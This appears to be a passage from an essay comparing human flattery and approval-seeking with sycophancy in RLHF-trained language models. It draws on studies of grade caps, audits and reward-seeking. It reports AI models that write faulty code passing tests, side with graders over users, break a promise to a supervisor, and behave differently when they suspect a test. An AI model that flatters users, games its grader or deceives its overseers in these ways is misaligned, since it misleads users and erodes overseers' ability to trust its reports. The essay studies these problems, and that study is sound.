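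| Pupils | Partly | Yes | After many lessons | Rarely |
| Customers of large companies | Usually | Mostly general satisfaction | Yes | Usually |
| Amazon reviewers | Depends on the product | No | Usually once | Yes |
| Heart patients | Partly | Mostly no | Rarely | Not in an emergency |

Pupils can rarely choose another teacher, but their answers were still informative, so having alternatives can't be essential for approval to track quality. Several of the failures show that the other conditions are not sufficient.

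- *Questions about events.* Most of Fenton and colleagues' questions were of this kind, and the most satisfied patients were still more likely to die.
- *Repeated judgement.* People who use social media judge hundreds of posts a day, and Twitter's ranking still chose political tweets that they didn't want. Repetition helps only if the evaluator learns something between one judgement and the next.
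- *Seeing the result and having alternatives.* Drivers in New York learned at once whether their car had passed its emissions test and could choose another garage, but garages with more competitors were more lenient.

The drivers come close to meeting all four conditions, since they also judge a specific event and come back for the next test, but they have no wish for an accurate result. The conditions help evaluators get what they want, which improves quality only if they want quality. Pupils mostly gain from learning, and heart patients certainly want to survive. Someone who asks a chatbot to confirm that an ex-partner was entirely to blame may be more like the drivers.

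### Code, facts and life advice

In AI training, these conditions vary widely by task. A programmer who runs a chatbot's code can see within a minute whether it works, usually has a reason to want working code, and can ask for another version. Conditions for approval to track quality are about as favourable here as they get, but approval can still reward bad code. Wen and colleagues' evaluators could also run the programs, and a model learned in training to write faulty ones that passed their simple tests.

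When a unit test or proof checker can judge the answers, a developer can often use it to score them instead of relying on human approval. Shapira and colleagues distinguish faults in such checkers from bias in reward models trained on human choices. A checker that rewards a wrong answer was badly written and can be fixed. A reward model that favours agreement may be accurately reproducing the choices it was trained on, in which case more data of the same kind won't help.

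A rater can check the answer to a factual question if the developer allows the time. Feedback on a short story is harder to check, since there may be no agreed verdict to look up.

Advice about a marriage or a career does not meet most of the conditions. A paid rater never meets the spouse, and users rate the advice before they find out how it worked out. Raters also generally choose the answer they think is better overall, which is closer to a star rating than to the pupils' survey.

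Raters always have an alternative because they compare two answers, but both usually come from the same model or similar ones. If both flatter the user, the rater can't choose a candid answer.

### Are newer models less sycophantic?

Developers now have every reason to work on the problem, and nothing in the theory prevents a model from improving while it still trains partly on human preferences. Scores from different tests are a poor way to find out whether this has happened. Batzner and colleagues found five main methods of measuring sycophancy, and they don't measure the same thing:

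- giving the model a description of the user and checking whether its answers shift to match;
- asking "Are you sure?" after a correct answer;
- planting misleading words in the question;
- pairing an image with a false statement about it;
- having another language model judge the answers.

A model could improve on one of these measures and get worse on another. Each method also has weaknesses. A model that adapts to a described user may just be personalizing its answer sensibly, and an AI judge has biases of its own. The "Are you sure?" test can't by itself distinguish deference from ordinary unreliability. Suppose a model abandons 20% of its correct answers when a user questions them, but would also change 15% of them if asked the same question again. The user's doubt then accounts for only 5 of those 20 percentage points.

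To compare a 2026 model with a 2023 one, a tester would have to give both the same prompts, with and without the user's opinion, and have the same judge mark the answers. Some prompts should include a correct user opinion, because otherwise a model that always disagrees would score well. A lower sycophancy rate in a developer's system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model, is weak evidence of a general improvement if the developer has changed the test since the previous card.

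Finding out what caused an improvement is even harder. A developer who changes the preference data, adds a penalty for flattery and starts from a more capable model can't tell from the final score which change helped. Starting from a more capable model could matter a good deal on factual questions. By Shapira and colleagues' formula, a model might resist users' factual mistakes better just because it knows more, even if raters like agreement as much as before.

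There is some evidence against relying on this. Shapira and colleagues cite studies of earlier models in which sycophancy tended to increase with size. Knowledge would also help least with questions like the ones in Cheng and colleagues' study, about who was in the wrong in a personal conflict. No fact that a model could memorize settles whether someone owes a friend an apology, so less sycophancy on trivia questions is weak evidence of less sycophancy in advice about personal conflicts.

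## Paid people and trained models as optimizers

An employee who starts flattering the boss for a bonus already had aims, habits and scruples. Some of these conflict with the incentive, so a few people refuse, many flatter only when it pays, and most could stop if the bonus ended. Training, by contrast, changes the parameters that produce an AI model's behaviour. A model can learn to flatter without having any honest habits to overcome, so it may have none to return to if the developer later removes the reward for flattery.

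On the other hand, a model doesn't slack off when training ends and the rewards stop. Prendergast's firm can get honest reports by giving up incentive pay, but its workers then have less reason to make an effort. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that most people dislike work, whereas a developer could in principle design an AI agent's rewards so that it never shirks.

### A model as a workforce

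Organizations can also become more sycophantic without changing anyone's character. If 30% of a firm's managers are flatterers, and over a year the firm keeps 90% of them but only 60% of the frank managers, flatterers will make up 39% of those who remain. If a fifth of the remaining frank managers also start flattering, the share rises to 51%.

An equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection separates the two effects:

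$$\Delta T=\mathrm{Cov}(\omega,s)+\mathrm{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

Here *T* is the average level of a trait in a population, *s* is each member's level, and *ω* is the factor by which a member's share of the population grows or shrinks. In the example, the first term adds 9 percentage points because of who stays, and the second adds 12 because those who stay have changed.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) applies the equation to reinforcement learning. The population is all the answers a model might give, and training makes some of them more probable and others less. An answer that agrees with a user's mistake is just as sycophantic after training as before, so the second term is zero and selection accounts for the whole change. In the idealized version of RLHF that Shapira and colleagues analysed, the remaining term equals their formula for the rate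 of agreement.

By this account, training is more like a firm that promotes its flatterers than like a person who works out that flattery is rewarded. The comparison is limited because a firm can dismiss one manager without affecting the others, while a model's answers all come from the same parameters, so training on one kind of question can change the answers to very different ones. Hadfield and Koh give the example of a model that other researchers had trained to write code with security holes. The model also began to suggest hiring an assassin to solve trouble with a spouse.

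A model also starts reinforcement learning with habits from earlier training. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* argues that what a model learns can depend heavily on the strategies it happens to try first, because early successes make those strategies more common, which leads to further successes. The model's earlier habits therefore influence the result, somewhat as an employee's character does, although later training can gradually remove them.

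### Learning to agree without a rater

Selection can spread a trait that nobody selected for. Soubki and colleagues give the example of the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev, who began breeding silver foxes for tameness in 1959. Within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears and spotted coats. Soubki and colleagues wanted to see whether sycophancy could similarly spread as a side effect of training that rewards only correct answers.

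They trained a very small model, with half a billion parameters, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint, such as "Another person suggested D", except in a control version of the experiment. The hints were correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the version. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right. The researchers ran each version three times, then tested the models with hints that were always wrong.

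| Hints correct during training | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
|---|---|
| No hints | 0 of 3 |
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

The model could have learned to do the sums, since the control runs reached 99% accuracy. But the questions had four options, so guessing earned a reward 25% of the time, and copying a hint that was right half the time was an easy way to double that. A model that finds this shortcut early may never stop using it. The training method compared eight answers to each question, and if all eight copy the hint, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from that question. This would also explain why runs with identical hint accuracy ended so differently.

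These runs had no raters who might enjoy agreement, so replacing human approval with an automatic correctness check isn't enough to rule out sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggested something similar about human choices, that a model rewarded for agreeing with users who are right may keep agreeing when they are wrong. Still, following a hint about arithmetic is a narrow kind of sycophancy, and a larger model that can already multiply would gain less from the hint.

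### Does a model want its reward?

A flatterer at work usually wants something, such as a promotion. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* against assuming that a trained model wants its reward in the same way.

Turner's argument depends on what reward does in training. The model produces an answer, a program computes a number as the reward, and the training algorithm uses that number to adjust the model's parameters. The model doesn't receive the reward the way a person receives a payment. The adjustment strengthens whatever computation led to the answer, and that computation may have nothing to do with reward.

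Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, quotes an example based on Turner's essay. A robot rewarded for tidying up might acquire a rule such as "if the trash detector activates near the centre of view, grab the trash". Following the rule earns reward, but the rule itself doesn't refer to reward. A sycophantic chatbot might similarly have learned a rule like "if the user states an opinion, support it", with no aim beyond that.

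Turner's argument shows that a model doesn't have to pursue reward, but some models still might. A commenter who broadly agreed with the essay *Models Don't Get Reward* wrote that a model may or may not be trying to maximize something, and that if it is, it only started because of training. A model that has read a great deal about AI can work out that a program probably scores its answers. Reasoning about what that program will accept might then earn high scores, and training would strengthen that reasoning as it does any other computation that earns them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls this a natural hypothesis because wanting reward is a simple goal that leads to rewarded behaviour without any further reasoning about why the behaviour is useful.

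The two kinds of sycophant would look the same in ordinary use but respond differently to a change of grader. Suppose a developer switches to a grader that dislikes flattery, and the model knows this. A model with a habit of flattering would continue until training removed the habit. A model that sought reward would stop flattering immediately, and might start again if it believed the old grader had returned. In Prendergast's terms, the second model treats the grader as its boss, and the user matters to it only as far as the grader cares about the user.

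### Changing what a model believes about its grader

To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research changed models' beliefs about their graders (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

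Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well. Some models recognized such prompts as a test, and one reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. The researchers therefore gave the models the beliefs through further training.

1. They wrote a description of an invented world in which, for example, OpenAI's graders prefer one style of programming and users prefer the opposite style.
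2. A language model turned each party's preference into roughly 4,600 documents, such as news articles, internal memos and training manuals. The documents described what people and graders prefer, and avoided describing how AI models behave, so that the trained model couldn't simply imitate them.
3. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
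4. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each used a given style.

Users and graders must want opposite things for the experiment to show which of them a model is trying to please. In early experiments the researchers told models only one party's preference, and the models often inferred that everyone else shared it. A model that adopted the grader's favourite style might then have been trying to please users.

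The researchers also checked the method on three models that they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. In tests on short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one training run. On average across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. When the documents described a conflict between two of these other parties, the results changed comparatively little during training. So the later versions seem to have become more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to anything they had read about.

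In another task, the model could get the work done only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| What the documents described | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership prefers honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership prefers finishing the task | 24% | 9% |
| Difference | 16 percentage points | 78 percentage points |

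The later version already broke the promise close to 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to be dishonest. The 9% figure is more surprising, because the model became very honest when it believed that honesty would earn reward, even though the documents claimed that its developer's leadership wanted the opposite. An evaluator who saw only that version would probably have concluded that it valued honesty.

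The figures come from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training, so they don't describe the o3 that the public used. The trend was stronger on some tasks than on others, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, mostly programming. The documents may also have had side effects. In the earlier version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate. The researchers suspect this happened because reading so much about honesty made honesty more prominent.

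At least one attempt to repeat the finding on another model has failed. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not find the effect in Olmo 3, an openly documented model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Olmo 3 and o3 were trained differently, so both results could be right, but the failure is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking.

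Neither study tested whether ordinary chatbot flattery is a habit or an attempt to please a grader. In a discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, one of the researchers agreed that the method could be used on sycophancy but said they had hardly explored its other uses. Sycophancy doesn't require wanting reward, since nothing in Soubki and colleagues' arithmetic experiment suggests that their tiny model had any concept of a grader.

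### Why variety might favour reward-seeking

Reward-seeking may depend on how varied the training is. A model trained on a single kind of task can earn reward through a habit that works only there. With many kinds of task, it has to learn a separate habit for each or find a strategy that works for all of them.

In a toy example of how this could matter, training has 12 rounds, and each round doubles the odds of any strategy that earned reward in it. A narrow habit earns reward only in rounds on its own kind of task. The strategy of working out what the grader wants earns reward in every round, but on each kind of task it starts out 1,000 times less likely than the narrow habit.

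| Kinds of task | Rounds that help each narrow habit | Rounds that help the general strategy | Final odds, general strategy to narrow habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 1 to 1,000 |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | about 1 to 16 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | about 1 to 4 |
| 12 | 1 | 12 | about 2 to 1 |

The amount of training is the same in every row. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) develops a much more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training with the same computing power favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. An earlier toy model, described in *Physics of RL*, gives a similar result: enough variety could make reward-seeking reasoning dominant by the end of training, however rare it was at the start.

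Variety favours any strategy that works everywhere, though, including doing what the user asked for. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that seeks reward and one that does what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The reward-seeking model has an advantage only where the grader makes mistakes. So the prediction is more worrying for tasks like life advice, where graders can easily reward the wrong answer, than for tasks with a reliable check.

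### How far training can push a score

Employees also eventually stop optimizing for approval, because another compliment takes effort, might look ridiculous, and brings less reward than the last one. A training algorithm continues until the developer stops it.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the consequences in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been very expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then adjusted language models to score highly on the smaller ones. The scores from the smaller models kept rising, while the score from the large model rose at first and then fell.

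They found that simple curves fitted the large model's score. Let *d* be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the adjusted model's answers have moved from the original's. The gains from picking the highest-scoring of several answers, and from reinforcement learning, were roughly

$$R_{\text{picking}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha'-\beta'\ln d)$$

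where the constants depend on the smaller reward model and can differ between the two methods. In both formulas the first part is the benefit of moving towards better answers, and the second is the growing cost of exploiting the reward model's mistakes. The first curve peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and is back where it started at twice that distance. The second peaks after about 37% of the distance at which the gain disappears.

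With invented values of *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.2, picking the best of about 1,400 answers gives the largest gain, and picking the best of about 200 billion loses all of it. Picking from a sample is therefore a fairly gentle form of optimization. Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak, but a developer who sees only the reward model's rising score still can't tell when the true score has started to fall.

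The experiment is now several years old, and it used another model in place of human preferences. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues found a similar decline in methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. In Wen and colleagues' later experiments with real people, approval rose while accuracy stayed nearly flat instead of falling, but the experiments didn't vary the optimization pressure enough to trace a curve. Soubki and colleagues found that a side effect like following hints can grow even when the reward is correct, so improving the reward model may not remove it.

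### Are more capable agents more harmful?

Economists have studied unreliable agents for decades, and Hanson thinks AI researchers should pay more attention to this work. His argument in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* is about agency rents, the extra income an agent earns because the person who hired them (the principal) can't see everything the agent knows and does.

Hanson lists many conditions that make agents harder to manage, such as hidden actions, noisy results and easy coordination among agents, but greater intelligence is not one of them. Most models of such agents already assume they are perfectly rational, and typically predict modest losses. Hanson imagines a twelve-year-old monarch who needs help running a kingdom, and doubts that the child would be worse off with a more capable pool of advisers. Cotra's story about an eight-year-old heir starts from almost the same premise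 but reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion.

Prendergast's theory of yes-men is a useful test because it assumes a perfectly rational worker. In the earlier numerical example, the worker had evidence about a number and a hint of the boss's estimate, and tried to match that estimate in the report. The table shows what happens if the worker gets better at the problem, at reading the boss, or at both.

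| Worker | Error variance of the evidence | Error variance of the hint | Report's average squared distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 3.50 |
| Better at the problem | 0.5 | 1 | 3.36 |
| Better at reading the boss | 1 | 0.5 | 3.73 |
| Better at both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.65 |
| Much better at both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.91 |

In this model, a worker who is better at everything gives the boss a worse report. But the report's error variance never exceeds 4, the error variance of the boss's own estimate, so at worst the boss pays for a report that repeats that estimate. A smarter agent can therefore do more harm even in a standard kind of model, as Hanson's opponents suspect, and the harm can also be limited, as Hanson expects.

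The limit exists because the worker can only report a number, and the boss knows this. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson, who examined whether the economic literature is informative about AI risk, make a similar objection to Hanson's argument. The vast majority of models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. Such a model can't show that unforeseen actions are harmless, because it excludes them.

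They also searched for models in which the principal is less rational than the agent, and found only two after talking to several specialists in contract theory. They consider it risky to apply the models' results to AI, because small changes in the assumptions can lead to very different conclusions. They don't think the literature supports the pessimists, either. Christiano told them that his forecast didn't depend on unusually large agency rents. As they read his forecast, AI systems earn ordinary rents and cause most of the damage later, using the influence those rents bring.

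Hanson answered that real agency relations already contain "plenty of unawareness". He argued that if models without unawareness failed to explain a large share of real agency problems, economists would have had strong reason to write models that included it. Carlier and Davidson replied that the economists they consulted expected little from such models, because the conclusions follow almost directly from the assumptions. Hanson disagreed because the conclusions of supply and demand theory also follow rather directly from its assumptions, and the theory is still useful.

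One of the few existing models of unawareness fits the subject of approval well. An employer doesn't realize that a worker can improve short-term results at the expense of the firm's future, and a worker who knows about this option takes it. Carlier and Davidson cite it as a model that reveals nothing unexpected. That may be so, but Facebook apparently didn't foresee how publishers would respond when it began to reward comments, and the consequences were bad but not catastrophic. Cases like this support Hanson's claim that institutions survive a good deal of ignorance. They provide much less evidence about agents that understand the situation far better than their overseers.

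### What contracts leave out

An employment contract can't list everything an employee should and shouldn't do. Economists call such a contract incomplete. Hadfield and Koh regard specifying an AI's rewards as a close analogue. A developer can't write down, or even think of, every consequence that matters.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield developed this comparison in 2019, using a robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. If someone puts a vase in its path and the reward doesn't mention vases, the robot gains nothing by going around it. A human worker whose contract doesn't mention vases either would normally walk around it. The worker knows what people expect, may feel bad about breaking things, and could lose the job or a court case. Courts routinely read unstated terms into contracts, and workers know roughly what those terms would be. Incomplete contracts therefore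 work in large part because of social norms and law outside the contract.

The same is true of approval. A doctor might get a higher satisfaction score by writing an unnecessary prescription, but also answers to a profession, to colleagues and to malpractice law. Where these influences are weak, as they apparently were for New York's emissions testers, the pressure to please has more effect.

Unlike the box-carrying robot, language models have been trained on an enormous amount of text about vases, courts and professional ethics. A chatbot can usually explain why a therapist shouldn't encourage drug use, but it may not act on that norm. The later version of o3 in Højmark and colleagues' work sometimes acknowledged in its reasoning that breaking the promise went against its developer's wishes, and broke it anyway. Training can make a model follow norms if it rewards following them, but unlike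 with the doctor, nothing outside the training does this automatically.

### Copies and missing colleagues

A flattering adviser can mislead only a limited number of people in a day, while a developer can run the same model in millions of conversations at once. This difference in scale matters less if the alternative is millions of human flatterers, but copies of a model make the same mistakes as one another.

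Suppose an adviser has a 30% chance of endorsing a bad plan. Three human advisers who judge independently will all endorse it only 2.7% of the time, so a second and third opinion are a good safeguard. But if the wording of the request triggers a model's agreement, three copies of the model may all agree whenever one does, and the chance stays close to 30%. Real advisers share biases and copies vary somewhat, so the true difference is smaller. Hadfield and Koh make a related point about AI agents that shop for people. A bias that all the agents share can distort prices even in a large market, where independent errors can average out.

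Organizations also contain people who object. Flattered chief executives still heard as much bad news as other chief executives, and OpenAI's testers noticed that the sycophantic version of GPT-4o seemed slightly off. An employee who sees a colleague mislead a client may complain, or at least gossip. In a private conversation with a chatbot, usually nobody else is present to do either. The developer could have another model monitor the conversation, but if that model has the same dispositions, it may fail to flag the problem.

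### Running the same model twice

In other respects, models are much easier to study than people. Park and colleagues could not give the same chief executive one year with flattery and another without it. Asking an employee the same question twice doesn't work well either, because the employee remembers the first answer.

A researcher can ask a model a question, record the answer, and then start again from exactly the same state with only the user's opinion changed. Sharma and colleagues did something similar by changing whether users claimed to like a text. Soubki and colleagues used a stricter test for following hints. They paired each arithmetic question with two different wrong hints, one at a time, and compared how often the model chose a particular wrong answer with each hint.

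Suppose the wrong answer is B, and the model chooses it 30% of the time when the hint is B and 10% of the time when the hint is C. The effect of the hint is then 20 percentage points. Counting every match with the hint would put the effect at 30 points, because it would include errors the model makes even without a hint toward B, perhaps from a common slip in multiplication.

Such experiments are cheap enough to repeat thousands of times, and Hadfield and Koh add that researchers can give them realistic stakes, which is hard to do with human volunteers. Researchers can also rerun the training itself, which a university cannot do with a lecturer. Liang and colleagues did this with two kinds of feedback, and Højmark and colleagues did it with opposite beliefs about what is rewarded.

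A rerun shows whether the user's opinion affected the answer, but not which answer was better. For arithmetic, the researcher can check the correct answer. But if a chatbot tells one spouse that the other was at fault, then says the opposite when the other spouse asks, at least one verdict must be wrong, and the comparison doesn't show which. The result is also less reliable if the model recognizes the questions as a test, as some of the models in Højmark and colleagues' examples did. People also behave better when they know they're being watched, but a researcher can't search their memories for a document explaining the test, as they might search a model's training data.

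## Institutional remedies and their counterparts in training

Most institutions can't stop relying on people's judgement, but they can change who judges, how many favourable verdicts judges can give, what each side knows of the other's opinion, and what counts as evidence. Developers can make similar changes when they train a model. But a remedy that worked on people may do nothing for a model if the cause it removes was never present in training.

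### Auditors who don't depend on the factory

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to submit an annual environmental audit. Each factory hires and pays a private auditor, who measures its emissions and reports them to the state regulator. Among other safeguards, an audit firm can serve the same factory for at most three years in a row and can lose its licence for a false report. But a factory could still shop around for a lenient auditor. The average audit cost about 24,000 rupees, while proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind of factory, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors apparently weren't taking all the readings they reported.

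*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different auditing arrangement, covering 473 factories. The researchers worked with the regulator and changed four things for about half of the factories, chosen at random.

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
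3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, often just under it. The new system cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or 80%. About six months after the last audits, emissions from factories under the new system were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those from the other factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, who face the harshest penalties.

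Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more honestly under the new one. The dishonesty therefore came largely from the arrangement, and the regulator could reduce it without finding more virtuous auditors or checking every reading. If each reading had a separate 20% chance of a repeat visit, an auditor who falsified ten would have an 89% chance of having at least one of them checked.

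The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. A factory could bribe its assigned auditor if there were no repeat visits, and auditors would still gain from a reputation for leniency without random assignment.

### Raters with no stake in the answer

RLHF raters don't depend on a model for business, so they have no direct equivalent of the auditor's conflict of interest. But people who rate answers to their own prompts have a stake in the rating, since the answer may concern their own opinion or short story. Using raters who did not write the prompt removes that stake, and should make models less sycophantic if the conjecture about people rating answers to their own prompts is right.

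It removes less than the reform in Gujarat did, since strangers may still prefer agreement. A stranger also may not know what the user was really asking for, a problem Gujarat's regulator didn't face because an independent auditor can measure a chimney's emissions as well as anyone.

Developers could also copy the repeat visits by having experts with more time re-rate a random sample of answers and paying the original raters for accuracy. This should work well for questions whose answers the expert can look up. For matters of taste, it would recreate Prendergast's problem. An expert's verdict on a poem is another opinion, not a measurement like the repeat reading in Gujarat, so raters paid to match it would do best by guessing what the expert likes.

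The closest counterpart to Gujarat's old system lies outside training. A developer that chooses and pays an outside firm to test its model is in much the same position as the factory, and the firm has a similar reason to be lenient. Duflo and colleagues note that in most of the world, companies also choose and pay their own financial auditors.

### Wellesley limits its grades

An institution can keep the same judges but limit how generous they may be. In 2004 Wellesley College told its professors that the average grade in introductory and intermediate courses with at least ten students should not exceed 3.33, a B+. Economics and most science departments already met this limit. *The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College* (Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana, 2014) compared these departments with those that had to lower their grades, mostly in the humanities and the other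 social sciences.

| | Change in the departments that had to lower grades, relative to the others |
|---|---|
| Average grade | −0.17 points |
| Share of grades that were a straight A | −14 percentage points, from about 29% |
| Students' average rating of the professor (out of 4) | −0.11, from 3.41 |
| Students who "strongly recommend" the professor | −5 percentage points, from 61% |
| Enrolment in the courses under the limit | about −19% |
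| Students majoring in the department | about −30% |

Enrolment in advanced courses, which the limit didn't cover, hardly changed, so it's less likely that these departments were losing students for some other reason.

The fall in ratings is some of the best evidence that students rate professors more highly for giving higher grades, because it came after a rule forced grades down. It doesn't show that professors had been lenient in order to get good ratings, though it does show that strict graders risked lower ones. It also means that Wellesley would penalize some professors for obeying the rule if it compared ratings across departments.

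The limit lowered some students' grades much more than others'. In the affected departments, Black students' grades fell by 0.36 points, and those of students with the lowest verbal test scores fell by 0.30. Butcher and colleagues think that generous grading had hidden gaps in learning, and that the college can now direct its academic support better. They acknowledge that more pressure over grades may have widened the gaps.

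Cornell University had tried a gentler approach in 1996, when it began publishing the median grade in every course so that readers of a transcript could discount an easy A. Students used the medians to find easy courses, and grade inflation sped up.

### Harvard's cap on A's

At Harvard, flat A's rose from 24% of undergraduate letter grades in 2005 to 60% in 2025, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Faculty Approve a Cap on A Grades*. In May 2026 the faculty voted 458 to 201 to cap them from fall 2027. The limit will be 20% of the undergraduates in a course plus four more students, which allows a larger share of A's in small classes. Overall, the share of A's should fall to about a third, according to *Faculty decisively approve grading changes*, Harvard FAS's official account of the vote.

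| Students in the course | Most A's allowed | Share of the class |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 60% |
| 20 | 8 | 40% |
| 80 | 20 | 25% |
| 150 | 34 | 23% |

Supporters of binding grading rules describe grade inflation as a collective-action problem, which fits what happened at Wellesley. A professor who is alone in grading strictly risks worse ratings and emptier classes. A rule that binds everyone makes it harder for professors to gain by grading more generously than their colleagues.

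Critics told GBH (2026), a Boston broadcaster, that the cap is an arbitrary quota and undermines professors' autonomy. In a student survey, 85% of respondents rejected it. Richard Thomas, a classicist who has taught small classes at Harvard for almost 50 years, expects the cap to cause "cut-throat competition" in courses that should be collaborative. Some students fear that classmates will feed each other wrong answers. Yu (2026), in *Fewer A's Shouldn't Mean Fewer Friends*, replies that many problem sets are nearly impossible to do alone, so students will still need one another.

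A more fundamental objection is that courses can share a grading standard without having the same distribution of grades. The student newspaper's editorial *Where the Grade Cap Falls Flat* (2026) gives the example of the Harvard-Radcliffe Orchestra, which admits players by audition. If nearly all the players are excellent, a cap forces the conductor to understate how good some of them are. The orchestra could opt out of the cap by grading everyone as satisfactory or unsatisfactory, but then no player could earn an A.

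Professors could also get around the cap. It does not limit A-minuses, so grades may inflate to A-minus instead. ACTA, a group that campaigns on academic standards, reposted a press report in which academics warned of this and said that professors might keep their classes small. Professors can award 12 A's in one course of 40 students, but 24 across four courses of 10.

The philosophy professor Susanna Rinard, who voted for the cap, has designed a course around the difference between an A and an A-minus (Rinard 2026, *I Voted for the Cap on A's*). Written exams, marked against a fixed standard, decide whether a student's grade is in the A range. Very hard multiple-choice exams then separate the A's from the A-minuses. Students can help each other prepare for the written exams without hurting their own chances on them, and any number of students can earn at least an A-minus. The cap hasn't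 taken effect yet, so nobody can measure its results. Harvard plans to review it after three years.

### Why a cap does little for comparisons

A cap limits how many people get a favourable judgement, but doesn't change what the judge favours. Suppose two essays deserve 90 and 88 points, and the student who wrote the weaker one has flattered the professor enough to gain another five. If the professor gives A's freely, both students get one and the flattery makes no difference. If the professor can give only one A, the flatterer gets it. A cap can therefore make flattery more valuable, even as it makes grades more informative overall.

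RLHF raters who choose between two answers already work under a cap of this kind, because they can pick only one winner in each comparison. A further limit on favourable judgements would have no effect, and the raters would still prefer answers that agree with them.

A cap on top scores could help where an AI grader gives absolute scores and most answers get full marks. The developer could require the grader to rank the answers instead, or to give the top score to only one in five. The model would then have differences in grades to learn from again, but if the grader rates long or flattering answers higher, the model would also learn to write those.

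### Hiding opinions and inviting dissent

Prendergast's worker needs some hint of the boss's opinion to repeat it, so an obvious remedy is to hide that opinion. Blind review, which many academic journals use, instead hides who wrote the paper. The reviewer can't favour a friend or a famous name, but the author may still have a fairly good idea of what reviewers in the field believe. Chatbot Arena similarly hides which model wrote each answer, and voters still tend to choose the more agreeable answer.

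If everyone knows the boss's opinion, an organization can try to make disagreement more common. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, asked groups of three to choose the best of four job candidates. In most groups, each member received only part of the information, and each part made the best candidate look worse than the others, so members could identify them only by pooling what they knew.

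| Before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Everyone had all the information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Disagreement helped even when nobody was right. Groups with some disagreement talked for about 70% longer than unanimous ones and brought up 71% of the available information, compared with 54%. One unanimous group chose a candidate without mentioning any information. The gap between 7% and 26% is only just statistically significant, and a similar experiment in 1985 found no benefit from disagreement among people who were all wrong. The benefit of having someone who is right is much clearer.

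These dissenters were sincere. Organizations often appoint a devil's advocate instead, someone whose job is to argue against the favoured plan. *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* (Valacich and Schwenk) reports that in past research this improved groups' performance compared with relying on experts without any such conflict. But it seems to help less than sincere dissent. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere minority with three versions of the role, including one in which the advocate was known to really hold the assigned view. The sincere minority improved the quantity and quality of people's solutions more than any of them did. In an earlier study, a devil's advocate had mainly led people to think of more arguments for what they already believed.

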